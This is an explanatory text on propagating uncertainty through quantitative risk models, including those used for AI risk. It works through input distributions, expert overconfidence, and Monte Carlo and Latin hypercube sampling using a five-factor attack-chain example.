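# Propagating uncertainty through risk models

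## What it means to propagate uncertainty through a risk model

A risk model is a formula or computer program that turns inputs such as attack rates, success probabilities and damages into an estimate of risk. Engineers and regulators have built such models for nuclear reactors, bridges and toxic chemicals, and researchers now build them for AI systems. The people who supply the inputs seldom know them exactly. Propagating uncertainty means working out what their uncertainty about the inputs implies for the risk estimate.

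In mathematical terms the model is a function

$$Y = M(x_1, x_2, \dots, x_n)$$

in which $Y$ is the output, for instance the expected damage per year, and each $x_i$ is one uncertain input, or factor. $M$ can be a simulation that runs for hours or a single line of multiplication. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, use a common form with three terms: how often someone sets off a harmful sequence of events, how probable it is that the sequence runs to its end, and how much harm follows. If attackers make 50 attempts a year, each attempt succeeds with probability 0.02 and each success costs 3 million dollars, the expected loss is 3 million dollars a year. Now suppose nobody can say whether the attempts number 10 or 200. The expected loss could then lie anywhere between 0.6 million and 12 million dollars. That is propagation with one uncertain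 input, and it gets harder when all three are uncertain at once.

### Distributions, percentiles, means and medians

A probability distribution is the usual way to describe incomplete knowledge of a quantity. Its most useful form for risk work is the cumulative distribution. JCGM (2008), an international guide to uncertainty in measurement, defines this as $G(\xi) = \Pr(X \le \xi)$, which gives, for each value $\xi$, the probability that the quantity $X$ is no larger than $\xi$. The slope of $G$ is the probability density, the more familiar humped curve.

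A risk model might give ten equally likely figures for next year's loss, in millions of dollars: 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 6, 10 and 68. The cumulative distribution at 4 is 0.7, because seven of the ten figures are 4 or less. Reading the same curve from probability to loss gives the percentiles. The 90th percentile is 10, since nine of the ten figures are 10 or less, and the median, or 50th percentile, is 3. The mean is 10, more than three times the median, mostly because of the 68. Morgan, in *Uncertainty*, a set of lecture slides on risk analysis, warns that in distributions with a long upper tail the mean may be very much larger than the median. Risk estimates often have such tails, so a reader needs to know whether a "best estimate" is the mean or the median. An insurer who charged the median in this example would collect 3 million dollars a year and pay out 10 million on average.

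Analysts often summarise a distribution by its 90% range, from the 5th to the 95th percentile. The summary they want from the output depends on the decision they have to make. CEA's *General introduction* to its uncertainty software, Uranie, uses the term "quantity of interest" for the number they choose, such as a mean, a standard deviation or a percentile.

### Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty

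Aleatory uncertainty is variation that would remain even if the analyst knew every fixed quantity in the model. *A Holistic Approach to Uncertainty Quantification with Application to Supersonic Nozzle Thrust* (Roy and Balch, 2012) gives the example of a factory that makes parts nominally half a metre long. With enough measurements, an engineer can learn the whole distribution of lengths, but lengths will still vary from part to part unless the factory changes its process. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and evidence could reduce it. In the paper's example, an analyst has only one observation of a model input, so does not know its distribution or even whether it varies, and would learn both from more observations.

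The distinction between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty depends partly on the modeller. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it with more data or a better model, and aleatory otherwise. The distribution used to describe aleatory uncertainty can itself be subject to epistemic uncertainty. Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, analyse a structure that fails when the load on it exceeds its strength. Strength has mean 50 and standard deviation 10, and load has mean 20 and standard deviation 4. If both are normally distributed, the probability of failure is 0.0027. That figure reflects only aleatory uncertainty. But engineers estimate the mean load from limited records, so the failure probability is itself uncertain. If the mean load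 were really 25, the same formula would give about 0.010, nearly four times as much.

Li and colleagues want analysts to keep the two kinds of uncertainty separate throughout, because blending them can bias the analysis and mislead its readers. Morgan grants that the distinction sometimes matters, but finds that elaborate displays separating the two rarely help with practical decisions. The case for separation looks strongest when deciding whether to pay for more research, since research reduces only the epistemic part.

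### The five-factor chain

Many estimates of AI risk come from chained models, which multiply several factors, often the conditional probabilities of successive steps. A small invented example will serve to compare the methods. Suppose an attack causes harm only if five steps all succeed. Let $x_1$ be the probability that the first step succeeds, and let each later factor be the probability that its step succeeds given that all the earlier ones did. Then

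$$Y = x_1 \times x_2 \times x_3 \times x_4 \times x_5$$

Nobody has observed enough attacks of this sort to estimate the probabilities by counting successes, so an expert gives every factor a median of 0.2 and a 90% range of 0.1 to 0.4. The expert thinks each true value is equally likely to be above or below 0.2, with a 5% chance that it is below 0.1 and a 5% chance that it is above 0.4. These ranges describe epistemic uncertainty. Someone who knew all five probabilities exactly still couldn't say whether the next attack would succeed, and this remaining uncertainty is aleatory.

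Multiplying the five medians gives $0.2^5 = 0.00032$, or about 1 in 3,100.

Suppose a regulator tolerates a probability of at most 1 in 1,000. The estimate of 0.00032 is about a third of that limit. But if two of the five factors are really 0.4, which the expert does not rule out, the product is 0.00128 and the attack is over the limit. The regulator cannot tell from the estimate alone how likely such a combination is, because a far more confident expert, with ranges of 0.19 to 0.21, would have produced the same figure.

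The product of the medians may also be neither the median nor the mean of the risk. Suppose two independent factors are each equally likely to be 0.1, 0.2 or 0.6. The product of their medians is 0.04. The nine equally likely products are 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.04, 0.06, 0.06, 0.12, 0.12 and 0.36, which have a median of 0.06 and a mean of 0.09. For some distributions the product of the medians does equal the median risk, but an analyst who has never written down a distribution cannot know whether it does.

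The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the first large probabilistic study of reactor accidents, the Reactor Safety Study, in 1975. An appendix, *Failure Data* (1975), explains that the analysts gave each failure rate a range and a probability distribution because a single value was insufficient to describe the situation. They also had a practical reason. The study needed answers accurate only to about an order of magnitude, so they could use data with large errors, which a conventional reliability calculation could not easily use because it needs accurate point values.

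### Four decisions behind every output range

Anyone who wants to replace 0.00032 with something more informative has four things to decide:

1. how to describe each input;
2. how the inputs depend on each other;
3. how to compute the output;
4. whether the model has the right form.

Analysts make these decisions even when they never discuss them. Someone who multiplies five medians in a spreadsheet has treated every input as known exactly, so there is no dependence between uncertain inputs to model. They have also chosen multiplication as the method of computation and assumed that the attack consists of exactly those five steps.

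Evidence enters a risk model through the descriptions of its inputs, and for the five-factor chain the expert has supplied only three points on each curve. Many distributions pass through 5% at 0.1, 50% at 0.2 and 95% at 0.4, and they can differ considerably above 0.4. Analysts also disagree about whether to represent ignorance with a distribution at all. The JCGM guide treats a distribution as expressing a state of knowledge and accepts professional judgement as a legitimate source for it. Ferson (2014), in *Uncertainty*, slides for a meeting of the US biosecurity advisory board, objects that using probability for ignorance amounts to "saying more than you know". He would use an interval for ignorance, though he concedes that interval analysis uses less than the analyst knows. Probability boxes, which put a lower and an upper bound on the cumulative distribution, are one compromise.

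Dependence between the factors is easier to overlook because none of the five ranges shows it. If all five steps get easier for a skilled attacker, and nobody knows how skilled attackers are, then when one factor is high, the others probably are too. Because the expert judged each factor separately, someone has to ask about the dependence or make an assumption about it.

Computation is the most tractable of the four. According to the JCGM guide, the model and the distributions of its inputs (a joint distribution, where the inputs depend on each other) together determine a single output distribution. What remains is how closely a computer can approximate it, and how much computing time that takes. Multiplying five numbers together takes almost none. For slow simulations, computing time can determine the choice of method. Marelli and Sudret (2014), in *UQLab*, describe a reliability calculation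 that needed about 10,000 runs of a simple structural model, then an approximation built from 200 runs for models too slow for that. Still, two analysts with different output ranges for the same attack have most likely made different assumptions, and better computing will not reconcile them.

The form of the model is also uncertain. The attack might need a sixth step, or there might be a route around step three. Morgan judges that this kind of uncertainty is often at least as important as uncertainty about the numbers, yet the CEA introduction notes that analysts commonly assume from the start that the model is valid. The NRC's guidance on reactor risk models divides epistemic uncertainty into uncertainty about parameters, about the model, and about completeness, meaning whatever the model leaves out.

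An analyst can assume a lot or a little on each of these points except computation. Ferson advises dropping unsupported assumptions and sets out the options roughly as follows.

| Assumption about | Strongest | Weaker | Weakest |
|---|---|---|---|
| The value of an input | A single number | An interval | Any real number |
| The shape of its distribution | Normal | A single peak | Any shape |
| Dependence between inputs | Independence | A known correlation | Any dependence |
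| The model | A linear function | A function that only rises or only falls | Any function |

Weaker assumptions are easier to defend but produce wider ranges. Ferson does not consider this width a defect. He says that analysts who find a range too wide should add the missing information, and that if there is none, a narrower range would be misleading. This argument may be less satisfying to a decision-maker with a deadline.

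Some authors write their choices down. Murray and colleagues state that they fit beta distributions (flexible curves with fixed end points) to every input, model shared causes explicitly instead of using general correlations, use one loop of random sampling, and make no allowance for routes to harm that the model omits.

### Where the methods came from, and why AI researchers took them up

Much of the approach came from nuclear engineering. According to an NRC procedures guide, F. R. Farmer introduced the idea of basing reactor safety on how reliably equipment limits the consequences of an accident in the early 1960s. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) reports that probabilistic risk assessment, which breaks a failure into steps and puts a probability on each, also came into wider use in the Apollo space programme. The Reactor Safety Study then applied it on a large scale.

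The study reported that its estimates for early deaths could be off by a factor of 4 in either direction on consequences and 5 on probabilities. Erdmann, Leverenz and Lellouche (1981) argued in *WASH-1400*, a paper named after the study's report number, that 15 and 20 were better figures once one counted sources of uncertainty the study had not considered. They also thought the study's median estimates of early deaths might be too high. For its later NUREG-1150 assessment, the NRC used random sampling to carry uncertainty through the whole analysis, and expert panels to supply distributions for important unresolved physical questions.

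Structural engineers came to the subject by estimating the probability that a load exceeds a structure's strength, and environmental analysts by studying pollutants, where both the dose and people's sensitivity to it vary. But Morgan recalls that in 1997 a US presidential and congressional commission on risk recommended against routine quantitative analysis of uncertainty, particularly in toxicology.

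AI researchers adopted these methods for much the same reasons as reactor analysts in the 1970s. The severe events they worry about have few or no precedents from which to estimate their frequency, and the steps leading to such an event are easier to think about than the event as a whole. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), which applies the method of Murray and colleagues to AI-enabled cyberattacks, explicitly draws the parallel with nuclear power. Murray and colleagues also criticise AI companies for setting thresholds for what their models can do, because a capability is only a source of risk, and getting from it to a probability of harm takes several more steps.

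Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that signatories to the Code of Practice under the EU AI Act are also expected both to model and to estimate systemic risks by "state of the art" methods, which the Code doesn't define. They find no consensus on what those methods are, and they question how far older methods transfer to AI. Classical risk assessment assumes that analysts can list most of the ways a system might fail, which is reasonable for pumps and valves but much less so for a deployed general-purpose AI system. There is also less data to work with. Murray and colleagues rely on expert judgement for their estimates, and because few people know both AI and the relevant field of risk, they have also experimented with language models prompted to answer as experts.

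## Choosing input distributions when evidence is thin

The expert in the five-factor example gave three numbers for each factor. Random sampling needs a full probability distribution, so the analyst has to choose its shape. An analyst with a thousand observations could draw a histogram and smooth it, but three judgements are too few for that. The choice of shape can change the answer as much as the judgements do.

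### From three numbers to a curve

The analyst first needs a quantity with a definite value. Morgan recommends a "clairvoyant test", in which someone who could see everything should be able to state the value without asking what the question means. "The retail price of gasoline in 2015" fails because the price depends on the place, the season and the octane. "The share of phishing attacks that succeed" also fails unless the analyst specifies who is attacking whom and over what period.

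The three numbers need definitions as well. A "low" value could be the smallest possible value or the 5th percentile. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, advise against asking only for a "best guess", because nobody can tell whether the answer is the mode (the single most likely value), the median or the mean. The best percentiles to ask for are also unclear. According to *Assurance for clinical trial design with normally distributed outcomes* (2017), experts tend to do worse on more extreme percentiles but may find moderate ones harder to judge. The paper leaned towards questions that experts find comfortable, and used the 5th and 95th percentiles.

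Next the analyst picks a family of curves and fits it. The standard method, as *A Least-Squares Approach to Sample-Based Prior Elicitation* (2026) describes it, minimises the squared gaps between the expert's cumulative probabilities and those of the fitted curve $F$. For one factor of the chain, that means making

$$(F(0.1) - 0.05)^2 + (F(0.2) - 0.5)^2 + (F(0.4) - 0.95)^2$$

as small as possible. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity is normally distributed, gets this down to zero. The values 0.1 and 0.4 each lie a factor of two from the median, and a lognormal is symmetric in ratios. Its spread is $\sigma = \ln 2 / 1.645 = 0.42$, where 1.645 is the number of standard deviations between the middle of a normal curve and its 95th percentile.

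No beta distribution on the range 0 to 1 passes through all three points, because a beta has only two adjustable parameters. A beta with parameters 5 and 19 is close to the best fit. Its median is 0.2, but it has 7% of its probability below 0.1 and only 2% above 0.4, less than half the expert's 5%. However, a beta can never exceed 1, while the lognormal does so about once in 15,000 draws.

Distributions with different shapes can fit an expert's judgments equally well. *On the elicitation of continuous, symmetric, unimodal distributions* (2008) gives an example in which an expert's median and quartiles match a standard normal distribution exactly, and shows three different curves through the same points. Experts often cannot judge probabilities more finely than 0.05, and with that much imprecision almost any symmetric curve with one peak would fit. In the clinical trial work, the facilitator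 therefore shows the fitted curve to the expert, who can adjust it until it looks right.

### Six common shapes

In the table, $a$ is the minimum, $b$ the maximum and $m$ the mode.

| Distribution | Mean | Shape and tails | Suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | $(a+b)/2$ | Flat, with hard ends | A quantity with firm limits that are close together |
| Triangular | $(a+m+b)/3$ | Straight sides, hard ends | A rough sketch around a likely value |
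| PERT | $(a+4m+b)/6$ | Smooth hump, hard ends, little probability near them | The same, with more trust in the mode |
| Beta | $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$ | Flexible, always between 0 and 1 | A probability |
| Lognormal | median $\times\, e^{\sigma^2/2}$ | Long upper tail with no limit | A rate, a count or a damage |
| Log-uniform | $(b-a)/\ln(b/a)$ | Equal probability for each factor of ten, hard ends | A positive quantity of unknown order of magnitude |

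The PERT distribution, named after the Program Evaluation and Review Technique used in project planning, is a beta distribution rescaled from $[0, 1]$ to $[a, b]$, with parameters $\alpha = 1 + 4(m-a)/(b-a)$ and $\beta = 1 + 4(b-m)/(b-a)$. The mode $m$ therefore counts four times as much towards the mean as either end. With $a = 0.1$, $m = 0.2$ and $b = 0.4$, the PERT mean is 0.217 and the triangular mean is 0.233.

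Those three inputs would misrepresent the expert in the five-factor example, who gave percentiles, not limits. Using 0.4 as the maximum would rule out higher values, which the expert gave a 1 in 20 chance. *Estimating the Mean and Variance of Subjective Distributions in PERT and Decision Analysis* notes complaints that PERT's original formulas are inaccurate and that there is no prior reason to expect a beta distribution. *Determining the Accuracy of the Triangular and PERT Distributions* compares both distributions with others that have the same endpoints and mode, and finds significant errors. Distributions specified by the median tend to fit better than those specified by the mode, which is a reason to ask experts for a median. PERT remains convenient, and modellers of AI-enabled cyberattacks have fitted it to their experts' answers.

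A lognormal is safe for a probability only if nearly all of it lies below 1. A count, such as the number of attacks in a year, cannot be negative and may be uncertain by orders of magnitude. A uniform distribution from 10 to 1,000 attacks puts 91% of its probability above 100, which few analysts would intend, so a lognormal or log-uniform rounded to whole numbers is usually a better start. For damages, the upper tail needs the most care. Cooke (2025) points out in *Wisdom or Madness* that losses often have fat tails, meaning that very large values keep turning up and the running average never settles. His example is US natural disasters with damages over 10 million dollars. A triangular or PERT distribution rules out losses above the analyst's chosen maximum. Even a lognormal has a finite mean, so its tail can still be too thin for such data.

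### When the analyst knows only the two ends

Suppose an analyst knows only that a factor lies between 0.001 and 0.1. With a uniform distribution the mean is

$$\frac{0.001 + 0.1}{2} = 0.0505$$

and with a log-uniform distribution it is

$$\frac{0.1 - 0.001}{\ln(0.1/0.001)} = \frac{0.099}{4.605} = 0.0215.$$

For one factor, the uniform mean is 2.35 times the log-uniform mean. This gap compounds when independent factors are multiplied, because the mean of their product is the product of their means. With four such factors, the uniform version gives a mean of about 6.5 in a million and the log-uniform version about 0.21 in a million, so two analysts with identical evidence would differ 30-fold solely because they chose different distribution shapes.

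The uniform and log-uniform distributions differ in where they place the factor within its range. The uniform puts 91% of its probability above 0.01, and the log-uniform puts half there. An expert could perhaps say which is closer. If the expert put the median at 0.01, an analyst who still preferred flat distributions would use one flat piece on each side of 0.01, each with half the probability, which gives a mean of 0.030. The log-uniform would stay the same because its median is already 0.01. With one such answer for each of four factors, the overall gap would fall from 30-fold to about 4-fold.

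### Insufficient reason and maximum entropy

People usually defend the uniform distribution with the principle of insufficient reason, which gives all possibilities equal probability when there is no reason to favour any of them. *Whereof one cannot speak*, a mid-1990s paper by Ferson, Ginzburg and Akçakaya on unknown input distributions, traces the idea to Laplace. George Boole rejected it outright, and the statistician Ronald Fisher thought people mostly accepted it because they didn't know what else to do.

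The best-known difficulty with a uniform distribution is that its implications depend on the scale of measurement. Suppose the average time between attacks, $T$, is somewhere between 1 and 10 years. If all values of $T$ are equally likely, the chance that $T$ is under 2 years is 1/9, or 11%. The attack rate, $R = 1/T$, lies between 0.1 and 1 per year. If all values of $R$ are equally likely, the chance that $R$ exceeds 0.5 is 0.5/0.9, or 56%. But a rate above 0.5 per year is the same event as an average time under 2 years. A uniform distribution for $T$ implies a density proportional to $1/R^2$ for $R$, so an analyst cannot treat all values of both as equally likely.

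A log-uniform distribution avoids this clash because $\ln R = -\ln T$, and a flat curve stays flat when the axis is reversed. It gives 30% either way. Other changes of scale still cause the same problem. For example, an analyst can assign a log-uniform distribution to the probability that a step succeeds or to the probability that it fails, but not to both. The analyst has to choose a scale first, and ignorance alone is no basis for choosing one.

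Maximum entropy extends the principle to cases where the analyst knows something. The entropy of a density $f$,

$$H = -\int f(x) \ln f(x)\, dx,$$

measures how spread out it is. The analyst writes down what they know as constraints and, among all the densities that satisfy them, takes the one with the largest $H$. The constraints determine the shape:

- a minimum and a maximum give a uniform distribution;
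- a minimum, a maximum and a mean give a piece of an exponential curve, tilted to match the mean;
- a mean alone, for a quantity that must be positive, gives an exponential;
- a mean and a standard deviation give a normal;
- limits and a few percentiles give a histogram, flat between neighbouring points.

For a factor in the five-factor chain, maximum entropy with limits of 0 and 1 and the expert's three percentiles gives a four-step histogram with mean 0.24. It spreads the top 5% of the probability evenly between 0.4 and 1, so the chance of a value above 0.7 is 2.5%, compared with about 0.15% under the lognormal. The result also depends on the choice of scale. A minimum and maximum that give a uniform distribution on a linear axis give a log-uniform distribution on a logarithmic one.

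### Whether ignorance should have a distribution at all

Ferson and colleagues think analysts should stop looking for the right default distribution. Infinitely many distributions fit between a minimum and a maximum, and the evidence gives no reason to prefer the uniform. The choice affects the results, probably most of all in the tails, which regulators often care about. So they regard default distributions as closer to "wishful thinking" than to science. Trying every alternative by hand soon becomes impossible, because the number of combinations grows so quickly with the number of inputs. They would instead calculate with bounds on the distribution, as probability boxes do. When they added four poorly known quantities, the bounds allowed extreme totals to be much more probable than the maximum entropy answer suggested. Evidence theory is another option, which weights experts' intervals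 as they stand.

A Bayesian would reply that this misunderstands the distribution's purpose. Morgan, like the JCGM guide, treats a probability as a statement of belief given the available information. On this view, a uniform distribution from 0.001 to 0.1 means that the expert has no more confidence in one value in that range than in another, and implies nothing about how often anything happens. The expert's probabilities must still obey the axioms of probability and agree with whatever data exist. Ferson and colleagues grant much of this. They accept that maximum entropy may be the best way to represent ignorance with a single distribution, but deny that a single distribution can express all of that ignorance.

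The Bayesian reply is convincing when somebody holds the belief. An expert who has looked at the uniform curve and would bet ten to one that the factor exceeds 0.01 has given the analyst real information. Often, though, the analyst has entered two limits into a program and let it fill in the rest, without asking anyone what they believed. The objection still holds in those cases, because the distribution doesn't represent anyone's belief.

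### How often experts' ranges contain the truth

Even a sincere belief can be badly calibrated. An expert's 90% ranges should contain the true value 90% of the time, but McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008), in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, put the typical figure at between 30% and 60%. Soll, Palley and colleagues, in *Overconfidence in probability distributions*, explain that people put too much probability near a favoured answer and too little on values far from it.

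McKenzie and colleagues tested whether expertise helps by asking 43 information technology professionals and 92 students at the University of California, San Diego, for 90% ranges on 40 questions. Half the questions concerned the industry and half the university, so each group was expert on one half. The researchers told everyone to expect about four misses. On questions with percentages as answers, experts' ranges contained the truth 44% of the time and novices' ranges 41%. On questions about quantities, the figures were 43% and 36%. For the percentage questions, the experts' ranges were better centred but also narrower, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Another 136 students predicted that experts would reach about 75% on the percentage questions.

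Evidence from forecasting is more relevant to risk models than university trivia, but not much more reassuring. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* reports on 93 experts who gave 75% ranges for four outcomes. On average, 1.82 of the four outcomes fell inside an expert's ranges, compared with the three expected from a calibrated expert. The experts still did better than 1,459 laypeople, who averaged only 0.49. Economic forecasters also do badly, even though they get regular feedback. The Irish Times' *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (2024) describes a study of 16,559 forecasts made since 1968, in which forecasters were 53% confident on average and right 23% of the time. However, the New York Fed's blog, Liberty Street Economics (2024), reports that forecasters' stated uncertainty matches their errors up to a year ahead, but not beyond.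 AI risk models often cover periods longer than a year, and the experts they rely on rarely find out how accurate their forecasts were.

The way analysts ask experts for a range also affects how often it contains the truth. Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts*, tested a four-step procedure in which experts give a low value, a high value and a best guess, then say how confident they are that the range contains the truth. Across three studies, with 21, 24 and 34 experts on infectious diseases or marine animals, 80% ranges contained the truth 68% of the time. A blog post co-written by Matthew Mandelkern suggests that the format causes part of the measured overconfidence, citing an experiment in which 80% ranges contained the truth 39% of the time when people gave a single range, but 57% when they gave each bound separately.

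An analyst could try to screen out the overconfident experts with test questions. Ten questions, a common minimum, will catch the worst of them. An expert whose 90% ranges contain the truth only 40% of the time has less than a 1 in 500 chance of scoring nine or more. But an expert whose ranges contain the truth 70% of the time has about a 15% chance, and a perfectly calibrated expert scores exactly nine only 39% of the time. Dharmarathne, Hanea and Robinson (2022) conclude in *Are Experts Well-Calibrated?* that a proper statistical test needs more than 50 questions, and that analysts can seldom ask more than 30 in a real exercise.

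Averaging experts' percentiles can make the overconfidence worse. If one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, averaging the percentiles gives 5 to 6, which is as narrow as either range and overlaps neither. Cooke and colleagues recommend averaging the probabilities instead, which spreads the result over 0 to 11. In one exercise, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The average of their medians was 533, while the median of their combined distribution was close to the true number, 200. Morgan warns against combining experts' judgments at all when they hold very different models of how the world works.

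### Widening the ranges

Since experts' ranges are usually too narrow, an analyst might widen them. *Assessing the Risk of a Canine Rabies Incursion in Northern Australia* rescaled each expert's range to a common 80% level, using the confidence the expert had stated. That corrects for experts who answer at different levels, but not for those who overstate their confidence. Wider ranges contain the truth more often but are less informative. McKenzie and colleagues compare two estimates of a house price, $480,000 to $520,000 and $200,000 to $800,000. If the house sells for $525,000, only the wide range contains the price, yet many people would still have preferred the narrow one.

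Widening the input ranges in a chained model also raises the mean of the output. Suppose the expert's range of 0.1 to 0.4 for each factor warrants only 59% confidence, which is near the top of what is typical for stated 90% ranges. With a lognormal shape and the same median of 0.2, the 90% range becomes 0.05 to 0.8. Almost 3% of the distribution lies above 1, which is impossible for a probability. After discarding that part, the mean of each factor is 0.25, and the mean of the product of five independent factors is 0.0010, compared with 0.0005 under the expert's original ranges. The regulator's limit was 1 in 1,000, so correcting for ordinary overconfidence removes the whole safety margin, even though the expert's medians are unchanged.

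### Checks before using the distribution

The easiest check is to run the model with different distribution shapes. For the five-factor chain, with independent factors and the expert's original numbers, four shapes compare as follows.

| Shape for each factor | Chance above 0.4 | Chance above 0.7 | Mean of factor | Mean of product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta (5, 19) | 2% | under 0.001% | 0.208 | 0.00039 |
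| PERT, with 0.1 and 0.4 as limits | 0 | 0 | 0.217 | 0.00048 |
| Lognormal | 5% | 0.15% | 0.219 | 0.00050 |
| Maximum entropy on 0 to 1 | 5% | 2.5% | 0.240 | 0.00080 |

The means of the product differ by a factor of two, compared with a factor of 30 when the analyst knew only the endpoints. All four means are below the regulator's limit, so changing the distribution's shape would not change a decision based on the mean, at least if the ranges are right. Most of the difference comes from values above 0.4, about which the expert said almost nothing. The analyst can ask the expert whether a 1 in 40 chance of a value above 0.7 is believable. The answer would probably help more than a better method of fitting the distribution.

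Finally, the analyst should write down the reason for each choice so that others can dispute it. An entry for the first factor might read: "We chose a lognormal because the expert thinks in ratios and put both ends of the range a factor of two from the median. We discard draws above 1, which are about 1 in 15,000. We have not widened the range for overconfidence. Using maximum entropy instead would raise the mean of the product by 60%."

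## Monte Carlo and Latin hypercube sampling

Once every input has a distribution, the analyst can work out the distribution of the output. Few models have a formula for that distribution, so analysts usually use Monte Carlo sampling, in which they draw many random sets of inputs, run the model on each set, and collect the outputs.

### The Monte Carlo algorithm

1. Choose a distribution for every input and state how the inputs depend on each other.
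2. For each input, draw a random number between 0 and 1 and take the value at that percentile of the input's distribution. (Dependent inputs need correlated draws.)
3. Run the model on these values and record the output.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are $N$ outputs.
5. Treat the $N$ outputs as equally probable. Their average estimates the mean, the middle one estimates the median, and the fraction above a limit estimates the chance of exceeding it.

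For the five-factor chain with independent lognormal factors, step 2 uses $x = 0.2\,e^{0.421z}$, where $z$ is the standard normal value at the chosen percentile. Suppose the first five random numbers are 0.31, 0.88, 0.52, 0.07 and 0.64. The factors are then 0.162, 0.328, 0.204, 0.107 and 0.233, and their product is 0.00027. That is one run. Over many thousands of runs, the results settle close to these values:

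| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Median | 0.00032 |
| Mean | 0.00050 |
| 5th percentile | 0.000068 |
| 95th percentile | 0.0015 |
| Chance of exceeding 0.001 | 11% |

If the expert's ranges are right and the factors are independent, there is an 11% chance that the attack's risk exceeds the regulator's limit of 1 in 1,000. The regulator could not have learned this from the single figure of 0.00032.

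The five-factor chain is simple enough to check by formula. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum,

$$\ln Y = \ln x_1 + \ln x_2 + \ln x_3 + \ln x_4 + \ln x_5,$$

and each term is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.421. The variances of independent quantities add up, so the standard deviation of $\ln Y$ is $0.421 \times \sqrt{5} = 0.942$. $Y$ is therefore lognormal too. Its median is $0.2^5 = 0.00032$, its 90% range is $0.00032\,e^{\pm 1.645 \times 0.942}$, or 0.000068 to 0.0015, and its mean is $0.00032\,e^{0.942^2/2} = 0.00050$. (These figures ignore the rare draws above 1, which make no visible difference.) The formula stops working as soon as the analyst swaps one lognormal for a beta, whereas the Monte Carlo program needs only one changed line.

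### How many runs are enough

Two analysts who run the same model with different random numbers will get slightly different answers. This is sampling error. If the outputs have standard deviation $s$, the sum of $N$ independent outputs has variance $Ns^2$. Dividing the sum by $N$ to get the average divides the variance by $N^2$, so the standard error of the mean is

$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{N}}.$$

In the five-factor chain $s$ is about 0.0006. With 100 runs the standard error is 0.00006, or 12% of the mean, and with 10,000 runs it is 1.2%. Halving the error always takes four times as many runs. A large part of the method's appeal is that the number of inputs doesn't appear in the formula, so a model with 50 factors needs no more runs than one with five if their outputs are equally spread out.

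Small probabilities are harder. To estimate the probability $p$ that the output exceeds some level, the analyst scores each run 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. A score of this kind has variance $p(1-p)$, so the standard error as a fraction of $p$ is

$$\frac{1}{p}\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{Np}}.$$

A relative error of 10% requires $Np = 100$, or about a hundred runs in which the event happens. For an event with probability 0.0001, that takes a million runs. In the five-factor chain, a product above 0.0106 has about that probability. With 10,000 runs, an analyst would expect to see one such product and would have a 37% chance of seeing none, which would make the estimated probability zero. Estimating the 11% chance of exceeding the regulator's limit needs far fewer runs, and 10,000 give a standard error of 0.3 percentage points.

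Percentiles fall in between. With 1,000 runs, the estimated 95th percentile of the five-factor chain will usually be between 0.00135 and 0.00173, so quoting it to three digits would overstate its precision.

Helton and Davis (2002), in *Latin Hypercube Sampling and the Propagation of Uncertainty*, consider computing time the main drawback of Monte Carlo methods, especially for slow models and for probabilities very close to 0 or 1. Their earlier review, *Sampling-Based Methods for Uncertainty and Sensitivity Analysis* (2000), covers ordinary random sampling and also importance sampling, which is one remedy for rare events. The analyst draws more often from the region that matters, then weights each run to correct for this. In the five-factor chain, drawing every factor from a lognormal with a median of 0.403 instead of 0.2 would put about half the runs above 0.0106. After weighting, roughly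 400 runs would estimate the 1 in 10,000 chance of exceeding that value to within 10%. The analyst has to know beforehand where the dangerous region is, which is easy for a product but may be very hard for a large simulation.

### Latin hypercube sampling

In the 1970s, a single run of a reactor safety program could take hours on the fastest computers, so researchers at Los Alamos and Texas Tech University looked for a way to learn more from fewer runs. Their 1979 paper, reprinted as McKay, Beckman and Conover (2000), *A Comparison of Three Methods for Selecting Values of Input Variables*, introduced Latin hypercube sampling. The analyst divides the distribution of each input into $N$ slices of equal probability, draws one value from each slice, and matches the values of the different inputs at random. The name comes from the Latin square, a grid in which every symbol appears once in each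 row and once in each column.

Swiler and Wyss (2004), in *A User's Guide to Sandia's Latin Hypercube Sampling Software*, work through a design with five draws and two inputs. The same steps can be applied to the first two factors of the five-factor chain. Each distribution has five slices, covering percentiles 0 to 20, 20 to 40 and so on. A random ordering of the slices, here 3, 1, 5, 2, 4 for $x_1$ and 2, 4, 1, 3, 5 for $x_2$, decides which slice each run uses. If a run uses slice $k$ and the random number for that slice is $u$, the percentile, as a fraction, is

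$$\frac{k - 1 + u}{N},$$

which is the general formula that Aistleitner, Hofer and Tichy give. For slice 3 of $x_1$ and $u = 0.525$, this is $(2 + 0.525)/5 = 0.505$, and the value of a factor at that percentile is 0.201.

| Run | Slice of $x_1$ | Percentile | $x_1$ | Slice of $x_2$ | Percentile | $x_2$ | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.505 | 0.201 | 2 | 0.240 | 0.149 | 0.030 |
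| 2 | 1 | 0.016 | 0.081 | 4 | 0.670 | 0.241 | 0.020 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.924 | 0.366 | 1 | 0.090 | 0.114 | 0.042 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.322 | 0.165 | 3 | 0.540 | 0.209 | 0.034 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.787 | 0.280 | 5 | 0.900 | 0.343 | 0.096 |

The average product is 0.044, and the exact mean is 0.048. Five runs can't get much closer, but they cover the whole range of both factors. Five ordinary random draws would land in all five slices of a given factor less than 4% of the time.

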